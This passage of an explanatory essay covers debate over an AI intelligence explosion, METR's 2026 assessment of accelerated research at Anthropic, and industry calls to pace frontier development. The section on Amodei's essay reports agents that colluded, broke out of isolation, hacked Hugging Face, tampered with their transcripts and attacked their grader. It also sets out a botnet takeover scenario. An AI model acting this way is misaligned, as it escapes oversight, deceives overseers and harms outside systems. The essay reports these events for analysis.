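Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce growth spurts. For example, if training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total compute. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help least with the basic design of models, where checking an idea takes a compute-intensive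 training run. The tasks that resist automation may therefore be largely the ones that need the most compute.

### How high a ceiling would have to be

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that more labour can help researchers learn more from the same computing power. Researchers with unlimited help could design each experiment more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and test ideas on small models. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

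The gain from efficiency disappears if experiments have to match the most advanced models, because better algorithms then improve both by the same factor. Small-scale tests have a similar limitation. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. That would be very useful, but Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests, so that the tests could keep shrinking.

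The best evidence against the frontier view is historical. Forethought observes that over the ten years to 2025 the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so fewer and fewer experiments of that size were possible. If progress in algorithms depended on them, it should have slowed, but it did not. This is strong evidence against a strict dependence. It is weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers was growing and AI companies were gaining a larger share of the chips, which could have offset the effect.

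Elasticities from other industries may also be unreliable here. Economists usually study cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever input is plentiful, and the elasticity comes out closer to 1. The estimates also account for extra workers but not for cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

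For these reasons Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity of at least 0.83 and a ceiling of at least 32. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, but that judgement is untested and rests mainly on thinking through with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour.

Even a high ceiling on the speed of research allows less progress than one might expect, because ideas get harder to find. In the model behind r, the quality of software depends on all the research effort ever put into it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this effort has been tripling each year, so all the effort to date equals about 0.9 years of work at today's rate. A year at 16 times today's rate would multiply that total by 18.6, which would take 2.7 years at the normal pace of growth. A second year at the same rate would less than double it. The next table gives the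 results for three ceilings, assuming that research reaches the ceiling on the first day and the chips stay fixed. These results do not depend on r.

| Ceiling on research speed | Years of normal software progress in the first year | In the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 16 times | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 100 times | 4.3 | 0.6 |

With a ceiling of 16 or 100, AI would therefore make several years' progress in one year, then progress more slowly than it does today until more chips arrived. That first year could still take AI from matching its researchers to far outperforming them, so the ceiling would not make the transition safe.

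Forethought defines a full explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. That is more than ten years of progress if software normally triples in efficiency each year. By the same calculation, a full explosion would require a ceiling of about 90,000, and so an elasticity of about 0.94 or higher. Forethought puts the chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. Davidson thinks that METR's 2026 findings count against the most extreme bottlenecks but don't test for a ceiling at several times today's pace.

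### What would tell the views apart

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss how far AI research could be automated. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), participants agreed that AI companies already use their best models to build better ones, and do so more with each generation. They also agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing for one now, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

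Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past one another because they had different models of automation in mind:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and the gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and then a thousandfold. Faster progress soon removes each bottleneck.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share here too, but the results are too small to pay for the next round of improvement.
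- **Amdahl's law.** This is the computer scientists' name for Thorstad's bottleneck formula. AI speeds up tasks such as writing code, and the rest hold progress back.
- **Expanding pie.** People keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but it continues to depend on them.

More data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. In 2025, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software tools the models had to use. Likewise, one side could see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of an explosion, and the other could say AI is just finishing the tasks that are easy to specify and check.

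Some observations would still help distinguish between these views. If researchers keep moving into new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, that favours the expanding pie view. If AI gets much better at tasks that have vague goals and involve many people, the Amdahl's law model becomes less plausible. Toner and colleagues also suggest watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and warn that clear evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation.

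Companies' budgets would contain the most useful figures for the dispute about compute. As AI makes research labour cheap, companies will spend a growing share of their research money on experiments if labour and experiments are complements, or on labour, both human and artificial, if they are substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

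## What measurements inside AI companies show

AI companies hold the figures that would help settle the dispute over compute, and for years outsiders had only what those companies chose to publish. The most detailed outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers *well-specified tasks*, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade.

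### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

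Not everyone on the team agreed about the doubling. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't properly check the conclusion, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR said they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

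In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it.

### The benchmark evidence

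The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into a single score, so that people can track progress even when old tests become too easy. Epoch AI's method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

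where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that took different tests can then go on the same scale, as long as the tests overlap enough with those of other models.

METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thinks most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

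The range is so wide because the index has no natural unit. Walsh and Chalmers both warned that claims about accelerating intelligence depend on how people measure it. Here, the result ranges from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, depending on the choice of scale.

Saturated benchmarks make the problem worse. If a = 1, a model three points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 95 percent, and a model four points above it 98 percent. A full point of capability changes the score by only three percentage points, which a few badly written questions could hide. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR's own tests have the same problem with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, note that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult.

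When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like a speed-up. Epoch AI found that three of four public measures of AI progress had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period, so the baseline mixes the slower progress of earlier models with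 the faster progress of reasoning models.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz points out that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic released its Mythos model, with no other change in the rate of progress. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dates each model, released or not, from the day most employees could use it, so all the models are on the same timeline.

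Together, the benchmarks make some acceleration likely, but its size is very uncertain. The more precise claim that progress has doubled relies partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

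The figure is a subjective judgement that applies to October 2026, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher described testing many more ideas now that AI writes the code, because a single experiment had often not been worth a day or two of programming. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

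Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

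If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of their joint effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent would put AI's contribution as labour at about 44 percent.

The argument depends on whether R&D compute grew faster than before. Steady growth would already be part of the baseline, so it could explain continued progress but not an acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of serving customers and don't show how much went to experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

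Tadepalli's distinction matters for the singularity hypothesis because a software explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips. If much of the speed-up needed extra chips, it is weaker evidence that AI could keep accelerating without them.

### The threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause.

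In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

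METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, from February, writing in May that its evidence was inadequate, although later evidence supported the conclusion that risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research long before it could do all of it, which is roughly what METR found six months later.

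In early November, in the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold, based on METR's findings and the policy's rule that an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But METR compared recent progress with an *average* earlier rate, while the policy uses the fastest sustained one. If Anthropic had a slow stretch in 2024 or 2025, recent progress could be twice the average rate but less than twice the fastest. Cotra and Anthropic may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

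### Why shares of code and work are not speed-ups

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, meaning approved and added to its own systems. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much faster Anthropic works. If a team used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80 percent, but total output hasn't changed. Total output is more informative. Lines merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. That increase may still overstate the speedup, because AI may write longer code for the same job and researchers do much besides coding.

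Kwa, a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code (Kwa 2026). All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. For example, if research output depends equally on code and on everything else in a Cobb–Douglas model, an eightfold rise in code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The most doubtful part of the argument is Kwa's assumption that a line of code is still as useful as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

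Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an attempt to measure research directly. The share of the company's R&D work that AI did under only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At this level, people set the direction and review results but don't direct individual steps.

That is a very fast change, but the figure measures AI's share of the work rather than the speed-up. If AI took over 26 percent of the work without taking any human time, people could concentrate on the remaining 74 percent, and the whole would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The gain would be smaller if supervision took up much of the time saved, or if AI were doing low-priority work that nobody would otherwise have done, since that raises AI's share without freeing anyone. But the figure leaves out work where people and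 AI collaborate closely, which may account for most of the current speed-up.

Two points are also too few to show when AI will do everything. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent in November 2027. A logistic curve, the S-shape that new technologies often follow as they spread, passes 90 percent around January 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. All of these dates assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of it.

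### Asking people whether they are faster

METR's best-known earlier result gives reason to be cautious about self-reports. In a randomised trial in 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

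This trial tested tools from early 2025, before coding agents could work alone for hours, though people still cite it as evidence that AI slows programmers down. When METR repeated it with newer tools, developers from the original trial were 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 percent faster, both with wide margins of error. Many developers now refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and participants held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put some people off, but METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI. Because these developers and tasks were missing, METR concluded in February 2026 that its estimates of the speedup were probably too low.

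The trial's conclusion about speed is therefore out of date, but its conclusion about self-reports is harder to dismiss. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers gave a median estimate that AI had made them three times as fast, but they said it had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gap would make sense if people use some of the saved time on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

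Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. The company said that Mythos had made employees about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt replied that this would radically shorten his forecasts if true. He asked Anthropic to define the claim precisely, and ideally to let an outsider do the interviews. By October, staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may also not speed up research by the same amount, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still wait a month for the training run.

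### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra reaches a similar figure by reasoning in the opposite direction. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the two sources of AI progress, better software and more training compute. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so software must account for all of the acceleration. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing roughly threefold a year, so it is reasonable to assume that the two sources used to contribute equally. On that assumption, an overall pace m times the old one requires software to progress 2m − 1 times as fast as before, so doubling the overall pace requires tripling the pace of software progress. Cotra's own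 figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra then uses a Cobb–Douglas model in which labour and compute for experiments have equal weight. If only labour grows faster than before, it has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. The table shows the results of the same steps for the range of figures METR considers possible, assuming software and training compute contribute equally.

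| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour needed, if AI caused all of the speed-up | Labour needed, if AI caused 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 17.6 times |

The answer depends heavily on the first column. Using the estimate that includes all developers' models, researchers have roughly tripled their effective labour, which is still remarkable but far less than a tenfold increase.

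The amount of labour needed to speed up software progress also depends on the weight given to labour. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour. With a weight of one-third, which Ho and Whitfill take from companies' spending, it requires 8 to 27 times. If labour is a poorer substitute for experiments than the Cobb–Douglas model assumes, the requirement rises further, and at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of software progress. So if AI labour alone has already made software progress more than twice as fast, the tightest limits on self-improvement are wrong.

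Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She therefore rounds up to about 10.

That adjustment looks too small. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has been tripling each year. In that case, keeping software at m times its old pace for t years requires

m × 3^((m − 1)t)

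times the effort that the old trend would have provided by then. After six months at double pace this is about 3.5 times, and after six months at triple pace it is 9 times. Squaring these to get labour gives about 12 and 81. On her own assumptions, then, ten is near the low end. But an 81-fold uplift is hard to believe when the staff themselves, who have every reason to be impressed, report 12. More likely, software is progressing closer to two than to three times as fast as before, or something besides AI's labour has helped, such as the extra compute that Tadepalli describes.

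A tenfold uplift here also helps more than having ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it however many people it hired.

She considers the METR report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

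### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

The benchmark data can't show whether the speedup compounds. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio between two average rates, so it would be the same whether the pace rose once and then held steady or was still rising in October.

Davidson separates two conclusions that people tend to conflate. The first is that AI will soon do all AI research, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He considers METR's findings strong evidence for the first. To assess the second, he divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the findings imply about each.

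| Stage | What the evidence suggests | Davidson's change of view |
|---|---|---|
| A higher capabilities score provides more research labour | Labour rose far more than he expected from two years' worth of progress on the index | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, but a limit at several times today's pace remains plausible | Slightly stronger |
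| More research effort raises the capabilities score | Some of the speed-up in late 2025 came from progress simply being easier than expected | A bit stronger |

The stages are connected, because someone who doubts that AI has provided much extra labour still has to explain why progress sped up. The natural alternative is that research effort produces more progress than people thought, which would also strengthen the loop. The one other explanation Davidson allows is that inputs other than AI, such as hiring or compute for experiments, also grew much faster. Tadepalli's argument is therefore important here, since it would weaken all three updates at once.

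METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months. But it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson finds the evidence for accelerating progress real but not overwhelming, and concludes that it "could still go either way".

### Good scores and good work

Evidence from open-ended work is less impressive than the index. AECI covers tasks that someone can grade, and METR is uncertain how far gains on them carry over to broader real-world ability. Brinsa points out that when an experiment gives a clear result, someone still has to choose the next one, which is often harder.

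METR saw signs of this gap in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Consistent with this, the November assessment concluded that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

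These findings are compatible with a large speed-up, since a model that gets four-fifths of the way through a task can save an expert most of a day, as long as the expert can find and fix the rest. But they conflict with the idea that people are no longer needed. The missing skills are mainly the judgement that Narayanan expects people to keep supplying, and AI would need to acquire them for the loop to run without people. METR's test dates from June, though, and Anthropic has built newer models since.

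### Ahead of a scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives dates for such a loop. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026. By January 2027 its AI triples the pace, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence. Many readers thought these dates were far too early.

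Mowshowitz says that METR's estimate puts events several months ahead of the scenario. But METR's factor of 2 covers all progress, while the scenario's factor of 3 covers only algorithms. By Cotra's first step, doubling overall progress means roughly tripling software progress, so Anthropic reached in October 2026 the speed-up that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. If AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up, it made software progress 2.6 times as fast, and Anthropic is roughly on schedule. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives a figure of at most 1.8, which would put Anthropic somewhat behind.

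Forecasters were mostly too cautious about 2026. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. But a scenario that is right about the early stages can still be wrong about what follows, because an early doubling can lead to either explosive growth or a slowdown. The next big step in AI 2027 comes in March 2027, when the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any person. Even in the scenario, these copies make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because experiments and research judgement hold it back.

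## Why builders of advanced AI say the pace is too fast

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Late in life he apparently came to believe the opposite. In *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat quotes a note that describes the 1965 sentence as Good's words during the Cold War and adds that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". According to the note, he suspected this because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. *Existential risk from AI* also quotes part of the note. The note refers to Good in the third person, so readers depend on Barrat for its origin.

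Many people who build AI in 2026 still want the technology and expect a great deal from it, but they say competition is making them develop it faster than they can make it safe.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the most detailed version of this view, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) still believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about a renaissance of democracy. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. By this reasoning, delaying AI would also lead to preventable deaths.

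He wants *pacing*, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He saw little sense in the pause that an open letter proposed in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of evidence about how AI can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two to study them, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

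Two developments convinced him. One is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. He fears that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. METR's findings, published two months later, support the claim of a speed-up at Anthropic but put its start in late 2025.

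The other was an incident at OpenAI. The company had given roughly 1,200 agents, AI systems that act on their own, a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The September review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the agents instead set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them.

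Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm that is just as misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

On METR's trend, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about 2.6-fold in six months and sevenfold in twelve. The trend doesn't show whether that is enough to seize the internet, and the internet's defenders will also have better AI by then. The forecast also assumes that developers make little progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals they intend. But the behaviour the forecast builds on has already happened, and Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have occurred across the industry,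 including at Anthropic.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
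2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Evaluators are meant to let outsiders verify that a company is keeping its promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down by themselves. Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down safely only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and that projects there will overtake them if they slow down more. His second essay on the subject, from November, proposes principles for legislation.

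### Three endorsements in one day

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), three of Amodei's main rivals responded to his essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

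Altman endorses the aim and doesn't mention the steps. Musk's three words could apply to the whole essay or only to its diagnosis. Only Hassabis says he is reserving judgement on the details. None of the three promises in his post to let in outside evaluators, the one thing Amodei had committed his own company to.

Musk's support surprised people most. Berkowitz notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he signed the 2023 open letter.

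### A year's progress in five weeks

Sixteen days after Amodei's essay, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The lead author is Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research group. His co-authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*), so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper's agreement with their earlier work on the software feedback loop is not independent support.

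The argument is the one Eth and Davidson made: AI expands the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words, each day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. If that counts as one researcher's day, then

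10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 20 million researchers.

Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

They then calculate how fast progress could become once AI does all the research. If A is the quality of AI software, their model says that

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β),

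where c is a constant, λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, as at today's pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

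This result depends on r, which is uncertain, since two of the three underlying intervals extend below 1. It depends even more on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share a limited supply of compute. Chan and colleagues list both problems among the frictions, and say they ignore limits on compute here for simplicity. In their earlier model, Davidson and Houlden set the corresponding parameter to 0.3. The next table keeps r at 1.39 and changes only λ.

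| λ | Twice as many researchers make research | Each doubling takes | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.6 times as fast | 76 percent as long as the last | 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | 82 percent as long | 23 months |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times as fast | 94 percent as long | 6 years |

The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it omits any immediate gain from handing research over to millions of automated researchers. Davidson and Houlden expect that change alone to make software progress about eight times as fast. From that starting point, even the last row of the table reaches the tenfold pace in about two months. A year's progress in five weeks is therefore plausible after full automation, but mostly because of this single jump, which could happen without an explosion.

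Chan and colleagues acknowledge that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would require, though they think newer systems are getting close. They also consider data a possible bottleneck, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. AI research can partly avoid this problem in a way that biology often can't, because agents can quickly test a change and learn from the result.

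They see three dangers in an intelligence explosion: AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and the checks that keep any one state, company or branch of government from dominating the others could fail. They also give reasons why it might go better. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people more warning. New technologies would still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could speed up safety research, and if several groups had similar systems, none could easily dominate the rest.

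They mainly recommend preparing to slow down. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide research spending, which would help settle the disputes over r and compute. Chan and colleagues also suggest embedding auditors in companies, limiting how fast capabilities can grow, and developing ways to shut down high-stakes experiments. AI research might have to take place on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to any other. They want countries to make clear in advance how they would deter a rival from rapidly expanding automated research, because a misunderstanding could lead to war. They warn that these powers could be abused, for example by a government that slowed down every company except its favourite.

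Unlike Amodei, they don't say that companies should slow down now. The paper says that self-improving models could create an explosion, although Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, describes it as saying that they "will".

### Warnings from inside the companies

Amodei took his title from a petition he had signed. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, co-founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories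 therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They don't ask anyone to use those tools yet, which may be one reason so many people signed.

Some of them go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody is willing to leave unilaterally. His colleague Micah Carroll expects that, at the current pace, a new model will significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks, and worries that the margin for error will keep shrinking. Sutskever warns that a badly designed international agreement could make things worse.

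Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his view that people at Anthropic understand the danger but feel they have to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thought the remedy might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

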